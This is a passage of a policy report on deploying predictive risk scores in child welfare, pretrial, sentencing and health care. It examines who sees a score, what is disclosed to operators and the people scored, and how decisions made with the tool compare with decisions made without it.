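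The right cut-off depends on what a high score leads to. Allegheny's second model, Hello Baby, also predicts long-term risk to children, but a high score leads to an offer of support that families can refuse. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which compares the two systems, treats Hello Baby as supporting a lower-risk decision. A false flag harms a family much less when it leads to an unwanted offer than when it leads to a visit from an investigator, so by the earlier rule the county can offer support at a lower probability. Privacy is still a concern, because the county has to search a family's records before making an offer.

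The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) separates risk scores from release conditions. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. A local grid, the *release conditions matrix*, turns each pair of scores into a release level, and a table lists the conditions for each level, such as text reminders or monthly check-ins. The judge can depart from the matrix.

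The same scores can put a defendant in different risk categories, depending on the local grid. In Calaveras County, a defendant who scores 4 on both scales is placed in Level 1 of 3, labelled "Low", with court reminders and the conditions the law requires of everyone. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* assigns the same scores to Risk Level 4 of 5, and a flag for violence adds another level.

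Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now discourages such automatic increases and says that a matrix should never recommend detention or money bail. Early versions of the matrix matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. The current version applies only after a judge has decided to release the defendant, because the law allows detention only in limited circumstances and after a fair hearing. Strict conditions can also do harm. The guide cites two studies in which monitoring low-risk defendants had no effect or made their results worse.

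In Los Angeles, workers had no agreed response to a high risk rating because their instructions conflicted. Nash found that the manual for Structured Decision Making recommended opening a case for every family rated high or very high, unless the worker explained why not, while county policy required a substantiated allegation. The county reviewed referrals that had ended in a critical incident, a near-death or a death. In that group, staff had opened a case for five of the 167 children with high or very high ratings and unsubstantiated allegations. The review left out families for whom things went well, so it can't show how many extra cases the manual's rule would have created.

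### Los Angeles: 171 cases found and 3,829 false positives

Los Angeles County's Project AURA tested a cut-off on past cases before anyone relied on it. The software firm SAS built a model that scored referrals from 1 to 1,000 for the risk of a death, near-death or other critical incident. According to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Uncharted Waters*, SAS applied it to referrals from 2013 with a cut-off of 900. (LAist described an earlier test that used 800 as the line for the highest risk.) The model flagged about 4,000 referrals, and 171 of them led to a critical incident within six months. Those 171 were 76% of all critical incidents, a high sensitivity, but about 96% of the flags were false.

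Nash reported that the county dropped AURA because so many false positives could overwhelm the system, and also criticised SAS's secrecy about how the model worked. The first reason is open to question, because the effect of a false flag depended on what SAS meant by the "special treatment" it proposed for these referrals. The flags came to about 11 a day in a department that received some 220,000 reports a year. That seems manageable if each flag had meant a second look by an experienced supervisor, but it would have been indefensible if each had meant an urgent attempt to remove a child.

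The county later tried a different model in three offices, starting in August 2021. Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services' *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) describes the trial as part of a wider effort to give high-stakes investigations more support, so this time the county paired the score with a response.

### Illinois: thousands of children at 90% or more

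Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool supplied by the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and the firm Mindshare Technology, to score children from 1 to 100. The state's child welfare department presented the score as the probability of death or severe injury within two years. The tool's alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding that more than 4,100 children had a rating of 90% or higher, and that 369 of them, all under nine, had a rating of 100%.

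Simple arithmetic was enough to show that those numbers should not have been displayed. If they had been real probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered severe injury within two years. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) counted 108 deaths in the 2017 fiscal year among children whose families had recent contact with the system. That count excludes injuries, but it would take thousands of severe injuries to bring the total to 3,690.

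Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a case matched past cases of death or severe harm, and that the wording on the state's portal was "confusing". It blamed some of the results on errors in the state's data and pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the cases analysed. The top 3% is unremarkable as a relative category, but the portal presented the score as an absolute probability.

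The tool also did not give a high rating to 17-month-old Semaj Crosby, who died in April 2017 after at least 10 abuse investigations. Any cut-off misses some cases, so one death can't show that a model is useless. Associated Press (2017) reported a broader complaint from the department's director, Beverly Walker, that the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much", and the decision to end the $366,000 programme.

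The department also had not tied any specific response to its most extreme ratings. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General found that private agencies had to accept families whose children were rated 99%, and that the department offered no extra money for more help or visits. After the first month, the contract covered one visit a month.

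## Deciding which operators see the score, and when

Illinois sent its ratings to caseworkers who had no agreed way to respond to them. Before showing a score to anyone, a deployer should ask what that person would do differently after seeing it and how it might distort their judgement. The answers can differ for two people working on the same case. A hotline screener can't see the family and may need a quick summary of its records, while an investigator can visit the home and form an opinion there.

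Deployers have six main options and often combine them.

| Who sees the score | Reason | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every score | Nobody lacks information that a colleague has | One wrong score can sway every decision in a case | Case notes cite the score where they used to cite facts |
| Operators see only extreme scores | Attention goes to the clearest cases | Cases just short of the cut-off get no extra attention | Decisions change sharply at the cut-off although the risk barely does |
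| One role sees it, the next does not | The second person can check the first | The second person may not know why the case reached them | Investigators guess the score or ask colleagues for it |
| The operator sees it after recording a first judgement | The operator has to think first | People may cling to what they wrote | Operators enter a placeholder to unlock the score, or almost never revise |
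| Only a supervisor sees it | Experienced staff decide who needs extra help | The warning takes longer to reach the case | The flag arrives after the home visit |
| Nobody sees it | The score can't sway anyone | The organisation holds a warning that no one acts on | Reviews of deaths turn up high scores that nobody saw |

The last option suits silent runs and staff planning, but little else.

### What each person sees in Allegheny

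Allegheny County shows the score only to screeners and their supervisors, at a single point in the case. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), they must generate the number or protocol label before they finalise a decision. Investigators and the courts have no access to the score. In April 2017, about 10% of referrals had no score because the county had only demographic data on the people involved.

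Allegheny County withheld the score from investigators "so as not to bias them", as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) put it. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who reviewed the ethics of the tool before launch, had recommended limiting access to trained staff who needed the score to protect children. In their review, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published with its response, they warned of stigma and of *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, an investigator who expects a dangerous home may see an untidy kitchen as a sign of neglect.

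Keeping investigators blind to the score also makes the tool easier to evaluate. Between December 2016 and November 2018, investigators accepted for services 45% of the families in the top category and 35% of those in the low category. Because the investigators hadn't seen the scores, this gap is some evidence that the tool identifies families who need help. But the gap is modest, and investigators may have relied on some of the same records as the model.

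Screeners stopped following the planned order in late 2017, when they were short-staffed and overwhelmed with calls. They began sorting referrals into three piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some referrals in the "not serious" pile later received high risk scores, sometimes after a week or two. The county had no monitoring that would catch this, and says it was lucky to notice. It now tracks how long each referral waits for a score.

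By 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had doubts about limiting access to the score so strictly. It still thought the original choice was right, but wrote that "far too many high-risk cases" were going without services or getting the wrong priority. It planned to consider giving the score to the managers who assign investigations or to investigators' supervisors, using it to select cases for quality review, or replacing the state's required risk assessment with it. In April 2024 the department reported that investigators and caseworkers still never saw the score.

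### Why a shared score weakens a second opinion

Suppose a screener and an investigator each misjudge 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose both see a score that is also wrong in 20% of cases, and each adopts it half the time. When the score is wrong, each person errs 60% of the time, so both err in 36% of those cases. When it is right, each errs 10% of the time, so both err in 1%. Overall, both are wrong in 8% of cases (0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 1%), twice as many as without the score.

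Each person's error rate is still 20%, so a deployer that tested the two roles separately would see no change. If both always adopted the score, they would both be wrong in the same 20% of cases, and the second decision would add no protection.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order of judgement with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the software's output together with the X-ray, while eight recorded a provisional judgement first. The radiologists agreed with one another more when the output came first, with a kappa of 0.55 against 0.49. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

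More agreement can simply mean that more people found the right answer. On the findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the output at once were slightly more accurate when the software was right (96% against 94%) but less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, such small gaps could be chance, but we would expect this pattern if people rely on the software.

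Double reading in breast screening relies on this kind of independence. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied German sites where two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Each radiologist saw the AI's result only if they opened a viewer with AI support. Both opened it for 107,769 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, or 41%. Whether one reader worked without the AI's result therefore depended on the radiologists' own choices.

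### Judging first, then seeing the score

Asking operators for a judgement before they see the score protects them from wrong scores, but it can also keep them from benefiting from correct ones. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the software. The software was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%), so more revisions would probably have helped. Recording a first judgement did not noticeably lengthen the task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol for accountants that also hides the AI's output until the professional has recorded an estimate. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first judgement.

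The German viewer uses a more selective version. If the radiologist judges a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the region, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. Eisemann and colleagues report that the alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, 204 of whom turned out to have cancer. That acceptance rate of almost half is far higher than the rate at which the veterinary radiologists changed their minds. One reason may be that the alert appeared only when the AI rated a mammogram highly suspicious, and required an answer. The study didn't compare this order with any other, and the second reader might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alert.

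In Douglas County, Colorado, a team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers discusses most child welfare referrals the day after they arrive. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-week trial in which teams first saw the risk score before their discussion and later saw it only after a preliminary decision. Seeing it early could save time and reduce confirmation bias, but staff feared that a team shown a high score would order an investigation without further thought. The county chose to show the score after the preliminary decision. The trial gathered staff feedback, and four weeks would have been too short to show which order protects children better.

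The county also debated whether investigators should see the score. An investigator who didn't see it might be puzzled by a case that the screening team had taken on mainly because of the score, and miss the chance to offer the family help. The county still decided to withhold the score from investigators, and tried not to assign a case to anyone who had been on the team that screened it.

### Bringing the score in through supervisors

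Los Angeles County uses its newer model to alert supervisors during investigations. The county's child welfare department argued that supervisors with heavy workloads particularly needed help managing their open investigations (LA DCFS, 2022). If a referral scores in the top 10% and involves a child aged 10 or younger, the supervisor sees a flag indicating that the investigation needs closer oversight.

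*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of deaths and near-deaths was 23% lower after flagged investigations in the pilot offices than after equally high-risk investigations elsewhere. This is the best evidence so far for using a score beyond the hotline. But the flag came with extra supervision, so the result does not isolate the effect of seeing the flag, and the offices may have differed in other ways. The county began adding offices in June 2025 and added the last one a year later.

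In July 2025, three offices also began flagging low-risk referrals that might not need an investigation. In the first five months, the flag appeared on 378 of 2,005 investigations. Staff told Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues that the email alert arrived the day after the referral, by which time a worker might already have visited the family. They also found flags on cases where the caller's account clearly warranted an investigation. Scores in these cases were typically low because the family had little history on file. A display should distinguish "low risk" from "little information", as Allegheny does by giving no score to families it knows almost nothing about.

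### Numbers, colours, ranges and reasons

A symbol on the screen can influence people more than the number beside it. In the veterinary study, the software showed a percentage for each finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of the findings rated 55–59% and 48% of those rated 60–65%. The scores in these two bands differ by only a few percentage points, so the triangle probably caused most of the increase. In the judge-first group the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. A deployer that colours high scores red has in effect set a cut-off, even if it did not intend to.

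Allegheny's evidence on its thermometer is of limited use because two documents report nearly opposite results. The implementation report found that 70% of screeners with an opinion were unimpressed, but Allegheny County DHS reports that 44% of all respondents called it helpful or somewhat helpful and 19% called it of limited or no help. That 44% is about 70% of those with an opinion, so the answers are probably reversed in one of the two documents.

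An operator cannot tell from a rank or a percentage why a case scored as it did. Showing the reasons can explain the score and help the operator check it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites interviews in which screeners did not know how the tool weighted its data, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. A list of the main factors could make these reruns unnecessary and might reveal that the tool was using an outdated record. It could also make a wrong score more persuasive, or lead a screener to mistake a statistical predictor for a cause.

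A 30% risk already means that what will happen to the family is uncertain. Adding an uncertainty range of 20% to 40% shows that the 30% is itself an uncertain estimate. Like a category, the range plays down small differences, but a busy screener may read only the top number.

### The admissions experiment

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of doubt at a selective American university. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw a single score from 1 to 10 rather than a range. The score came from one of two models, chosen at random. The models were about equally accurate and differed only in their training data, yet they gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%). For those applicants, chance decided whether the officer saw the higher or the lower score.

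Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow consistently as the models diverged further. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions depended little on which score the officer saw, and that the data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point.

Only about 4% of the applicants in this group got in, so an effect of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The result is also consistent with officers mostly ignoring the scores, or using them but disregarding small differences.

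The university presented the score as a rough signal for directing attention and attached no action to it, so the finding may not carry over to a tool with default decisions. Lee and colleagues summarise research on felony sentencing in Virginia, which found that higher risk scores led to longer sentences. However, a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment found little overall effect on judges' decisions. These studies do not establish whether showing operators a range would improve their decisions.

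### Can a deployer justify withholding a warning?

A county that knows a child is at high risk and hides this from the person about to visit will struggle to explain itself if the child dies. Dare and Gambrill make a broader form of this argument. More accurate predictions mean fewer children missed and fewer families wrongly suspected, so they see "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

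The same two reviewers nevertheless recommended restricting access. The positions are compatible because a county can use a score to decide to send an investigator without telling the investigator the score. Knowing the score adds little to what a careful visit can reveal about a child's immediate safety, and it could make the visit a less independent check on the tool. The county can also respond to a high score by, for example, sending someone sooner or assigning a more experienced worker.

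This reply works only if somebody who sees the score can act on it in time. It would be a weak reason to hide a deterioration alert from the only nurse on a ward. It is also weaker for Allegheny than it was in 2016, because the Los Angeles results suggest that a score can help during an investigation. Giving the score to investigators' supervisors, as Allegheny considered in 2019, would make the warning available without affecting the investigator's first impression, provided the supervisor doesn't pass the score on.

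### Who decides, and what to write down

The provider's default setting often determines which operators see the score, and when, because nobody at the agency changes it. A default can be well designed, like the German alert that appears only after the radiologist's own reading. But the provider seldom knows who checks whose work in a particular office, and a software update can change the display without a decision by anyone at the agency.

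A statute is harder to change quietly. It suits basic questions of access, such as whether judges see a score at sentencing, but a legislature can't easily test screen layouts. A court order also binds the agency, but it usually comes only after someone challenges a decision, as Eric Loomis did in Wisconsin.

Within those limits, the deployer is best placed to decide, because it knows the roles and can run a trial. But it is judging its own design, so it should put the decision in writing and let outsiders read it. Vaithianathan and colleagues' account of Douglas County's choice contains most of what such a record needs.

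| Item | Douglas County |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give staff one more piece of information when they decide whether to investigate |
| Roles | Screening teams see the score, as do supervisors handling referrals about young people in crisis; investigators do not |
| Moment of display | After the team reaches a screening decision |
| Evidence | Simulations with past cases, then the four-week trial |
| Review | Investigators go without the score "at this stage"; a randomised trial is evaluating the tool |

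If the record says "at this stage", it would be stronger with a date for deciding again and the name of the person who must do so. The record should also state which findings would change the decision, such as evidence that operators almost never revise their first judgement, and what staff should do when a score arrives late or not at all.

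## Deciding what is disclosed about the score, and to whom

After deciding who sees the score, a deployer has to decide what to tell people about it. A nurse who receives an alert needs to know what the number predicts and when to distrust it. A parent under investigation needs to know that a score exists, which records went into it and what part it played in the decision. The public needs to know that its city runs such a tool and how often the tool is wrong. No single document can do all of this, and much of the dispute over disclosure comes from judging a document meant for one group by how useful it is to another.

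### Instructions for the people who use the score

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state the tool's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances in which the tool could endanger people's health, safety or rights. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the tool performs for particular groups, what input data it needs and how to interpret its output. The July 2026 regulation postponed this duty, among others.

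Under Article 13, these instructions go to the deployer, so a probation officer may never read them. The deployer has to turn them into something an operator can use while working. For an imaginary hotline, that might be three sentences: "This score estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal within two years. The model does not use what today's caller said. A low score may only mean that the family has few records." A screener can act on each of these. The AUC and the description of the training data are more useful to whoever decides whether to buy the tool. The instructions have failed, however complete they are, if a supervisor asks five screeners what the score predicts and gets three different answers.

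### The American model card and its removal

US health regulators wrote a more specific list. In December 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised HTI-1, a rule that sets conditions for certifying electronic health record software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software (HHS, 2023). Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 "source attributes", which together form a *model card*, often compared to the nutrition label on food. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen itself, by drilling down or following a link.

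| Examples of source attributes | What a hospital can check with them |
|---|---|
| Intended use, and uses that are out of scope | Whether an alert built for adult wards may run on a children's ward |
| Developer and source of funding | Whether whoever paid for the tool gains from its recommendations |
| Training and test data | Whether the patients resembled the hospital's own |
| Use of demographic or social data as inputs | Where to look for unfair treatment |
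| Validation and performance | How many false alarms to expect |
| Plans for maintenance and monitoring | Whether anyone will notice if the tool gets worse |

A model card describes the tool in general, so it can't show a nurse that tonight's laboratory result is missing. The FDA's fourth criterion also calls for this kind of patient-specific information.

On 29 December 2025 the office that runs the certification programme, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), proposed to abolish all 31 attributes. It also proposed to end the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) points out that HTI-1 had cited two executive orders that the president had since revoked, and then gives four practical reasons:

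- Developers reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened any of it.
- The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had once forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis tools alone.
- The requirements applied to makers of certified software but not to other technology firms with similar products.
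- Developers said the burden was holding back innovation.

The lack of evidence that staff used the cards is a weaker objection than it sounds, because hospitals had had them for less than a year and nobody was required to publish how often staff opened them. The uneven treatment of competitors is a better objection, although it could equally justify extending the rule.

The California Department of Justice (2026) based its objection on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that it had opened in August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that important information was behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from their data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses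 rated AI transparency as important. The survey is good evidence that hospitals want such information, but neither side measured whether model cards had led any hospital to choose a better tool.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the label, and that some thought its real readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. That seems the right answer to ONC's point about busy clinicians, since a hospital's pharmacy likewise reads the drug trial data that few nurses read.

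ONC removed the requirements anyway in its final rule, HTI-5, released on 26 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, so the model card is still a legal requirement in early December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings, which covers the whole rule, including the 14 certification criteria it abolishes.

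One of ONC's final reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, is that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. But the FDA's policy is not to enforce device requirements against some single risk scores, so a tool could now reach a ward without ONC or the FDA having asked how its developer tested it. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

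A hospital can still write the 31 attributes into its purchase contract and ask for them again with each model update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital chain will find this easier than a rural hospital with one possible supplier. A hospital that skips this step may not notice the missing information until an alert starts to misfire and nobody can find out what accuracy the vendor promised.

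### What Eric Loomis could and could not check

People who are scored have more at stake than operators and usually know less about the score. Eric Loomis denied driving the car in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

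Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He claimed that Northpointe's secrecy prevented him from testing the score's accuracy, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments in 2016. On secrecy, it reasoned that he had seen the report with his scores and could check what went into them, which was mostly his criminal record and interview answers. It accepted the use of group data because the score was not the deciding factor, and the use of sex because it made predictions more accurate.

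The answer on secrecy is only half convincing. If the report had listed a conviction that wasn't his, Loomis could have had it corrected. But he couldn't have known whether the correction would lower a score of 8 to 7 or to 3, and he couldn't argue that the formula gave too much weight to, say, his age at first arrest. Checking the inputs protects a defendant against clerical mistakes, but to challenge the tool itself, the defence needs its weights, or at least an independent test of its accuracy.

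In place of disclosure, the court ordered that any background report containing a COMPAS score must give the judge five written warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
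- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no one has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population.
- The tool was developed to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who takes these warnings seriously still doesn't know how to use the score. "Some studies have raised questions" gives neither the size of the error nor a way to allow for it. A sentence such as "Of every 100 people in Wisconsin with this score, 45 were arrested again within two years" (an invented figure) would be more useful, but someone would have to do the Wisconsin study first. The court did say that the warnings should change as new evidence came in.

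The case itself also gives reason to doubt that written warnings are enough. Loomis's report already contained a warning, yet the judge cited the scores in ruling out probation. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the supreme court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. If the state's highest court struggled to understand the tool after full argument, a paragraph of cautions is unlikely to be enough for a trial judge with a crowded calendar.

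The warnings give a defence lawyer something to quote, but the ruling also requires the judge to explain the factors other than COMPAS that independently support the sentence. This requirement is probably the more useful safeguard, because an appeal court can check whether those reasons exist but not whether a judge took a warning seriously.

### A ten-euro phone contract and the right to an explanation

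The EU's Court of Justice treated secrecy differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too poor. The customer relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

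The Court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Showing how much different data would have changed the result could be enough, but providing a complex formula or a description of every step would not.

For a child welfare score, such an explanation might read: "With one earlier report instead of three, your household would not have been in the top category." A mother who knows that two of those reports were malicious then has something specific to dispute. But several different changes would usually alter a result, so a deployer can disclose the one that embarrasses it least. The explanation also doesn't tell the family whether the tool predicts anything well.

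If a firm says that the information contains trade secrets, the Court requires it to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The Court ruled out an Austrian law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A similar procedure in Wisconsin could have let a judge or an independent expert examine the weights in private. The two courts applied different laws, but the Austrian case shows that a deployer has options between publishing everything and explaining nothing.

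This right clearly applies only if the decision counts as automated. Since SCHUFA, that depends on how strongly the decision-maker draws on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers tools that only advise. It lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

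Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would not cover a ward deterioration alert that is high-risk solely under product law, and probably not a child protection tool either. Other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also depends on the same classification as the postponed high-risk duties, so a person scored today can't rely on it. People can't ask about a score they don't know exists, so Article 26 requires deployers to tell them when a listed system makes or assists a decision about them, with separate rules for law enforcement.

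### New York City's yearly disclosures

People can learn from a public register that a tool exists before anyone has to contest a decision. The AI Act sets up an EU database in which providers register listed high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them. However, entries on law enforcement tools go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read, so the public will see less about a police reoffending score than about software that screens job applicants.

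New York City has required its agencies to report their automated tools every year, under a policy first announced in 2018. That year its child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), launched a model that estimates a child's chance of being severely injured. ACS mentioned the model briefly in the yearly reports, the first of which contained 16 disclosures from across the city, but few people noticed. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) found that several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of the tool from its reporters.

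The details came from an internal audit that The Markup obtained through a public records request. The model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm. The variables include the neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of calls to the agency about the child. Race is not an input, but the auditors acknowledged that geography may be a partial proxy for it. They also wrote that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases".

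ACS conducts tens of thousands of investigations a year but can review only 200 or 300 a month, and it uses the score to choose which ones. In a review, a senior specialist may direct the investigators to interview relatives, call teachers or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS does not tell the family, its lawyer or the caseworker that the algorithm flagged the case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that nothing in the evidence her office receives even implies that such a tool was used.

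ACS's defence is partly persuasive. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* reports that ACS thinks the algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. Its spokesperson Marisa Kaufman told The Markup that staff make all decisions about interventions, that few cases end in removal, and that audits compare the model's performance across racial groups. The internal audit found that the model identified harmful cases more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. Without the model, ACS would still have to choose a few hundred cases, and would do so less accurately.

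That is a fairly good argument for using the model, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about it. An extra review can lead to more questions, calls to a child's school and a referral to lawyers, all of which matter to a family even if the child isn't removed. ACS also says that it hasn't studied how the reviews affect the outcome of cases and that an experiment to measure this isn't feasible, so it can't show that a flag has little effect.

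There may be good reasons not to tell a caseworker about a flag, as Allegheny's policy towards investigators shows. But Allegheny publishes what its model predicts, how it sets the protocols and who sees them, so a lawyer there at least knows what to ask about. New York could do the same and still keep individual flags from caseworkers. Telling every flagged family immediately might frighten parents needlessly, but withholding the flag from a parent's lawyer would be harder to justify once the agency has taken the case to court.

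The yearly report had too little detail to prompt such questions. A useful entry would include what the tool predicts, how many families it flags, what happens to them, how often the prediction comes true, and when someone last audited it. New York's audit found that because severe harm is so rare, predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". A register should include that sentence next to the agency's explanation of why the tool is still worth using. In 2023 the state comptroller concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI, so listing the tools was evidently not enough to oversee them.

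### Trade secrecy, gaming and information overload

Trade secrecy only partly explains why people are told so little about these tools. Northpointe and Dun & Bradstreet had formulas to protect from competitors, but ACS built its model in-house and sells nothing, and families learned even less about it than Loomis did about COMPAS. Most of what people need to know isn't a trade secret, because a competitor can't copy a model from its intended use, its error rates or the name of whoever paid for it. Providers have the strongest claim to secrecy over the exact weights, and the Austrian procedure offers a way to test that claim without publishing the weights.

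*Gaming* means changing one's behaviour to get a better score without changing the underlying risk. It is a reasonable worry with COMPAS, because a defendant who knew the weights could give misleading answers in the interview. It is much less of a worry in New York, where a mother can't change her age or the number of her children to improve her score. Calls reporting a family are an exception, because someone with a grudge who knew that their number and length counted might call more often and talk for longer. Jasmine Mitchell, a parent whom ACS investigated twice without substantiating the allegations, blames one report on an ex-boyfriend and the other on a disgruntled business partner. Publishing only the general category, "earlier reports to the agency", would give such callers little help, and the family's lawyer could still see the details.

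Besides enabling gaming, disclosure can discourage people from seeking help. A parent who learns that mental health counts towards the score may put off treatment. Karlena Hamblin, another mother in The Markup's report, had admitted herself to a psychiatric ward while her sister looked after her infant son. Concealing the variable prevents this harm only until people find out. A deployer that expects disclosing a variable to have this effect should reconsider whether the model needs it.

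Information overload is the most persuasive of the three objections, at least for operators. A clinician will rarely study 31 attributes during a shift, and 279 variables would overwhelm any parent. When the Court of Justice refused to accept a complex formula as an explanation, it treated the problem as a reason to explain better. ONC responded to much the same problem by dropping the requirement, which took the full card away from the committees that had time to read it. Before cutting anything, a deployer can easily test for overload by counting how often people open each part of the disclosure and asking a few of them what they learned.

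## Testing the tool together with the people who use it

A deployer can publish its tool's error rates and still not know whether its staff decide better with the score than without it. Staff may ignore a good score, follow a bad one, or learn nothing from a score that repeats what is already in the file. So the deployer needs to compare the decisions staff make with the score to those they make without it.

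### Why accuracy on past records is not enough

A *validation study* checks a tool's predictions against what happened in earlier cases, but does not test what users such as judges do with those predictions. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research*, a page for courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), still argues that consistent results across such studies should give practitioners confidence that the PSA, combined with professional judgment, can improve decisions.

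Suppose a hotline has to decide 1,000 referrals, each with two possible decisions, only one of which is right. Screeners working alone get 700 right, and the tool alone would get 800 right. Screeners who see the score follow it half the time when they disagree with it, and they can't tell when it is wrong.

| Cases in which | Number | Screener alone | Tool alone | Screener with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
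| Both are right | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Only the tool is right | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Only the screener is right | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both are wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | | 700 | 800 | 750 |

A validation study reports only the 800 cases that the tool gets right on its own. Screeners who use the tool get more cases right than the 700 they get right alone, but fewer than 800. If they accepted the tool's answer in 90% of the disagreements where it was right, they would still have to reject it in more than 20% of those where it was wrong to beat 800. They could also do worse with the tool than without it. If they accepted its answer in 20% of the disagreements where it was right and 80% of those where it was wrong, they would get 660 cases right.

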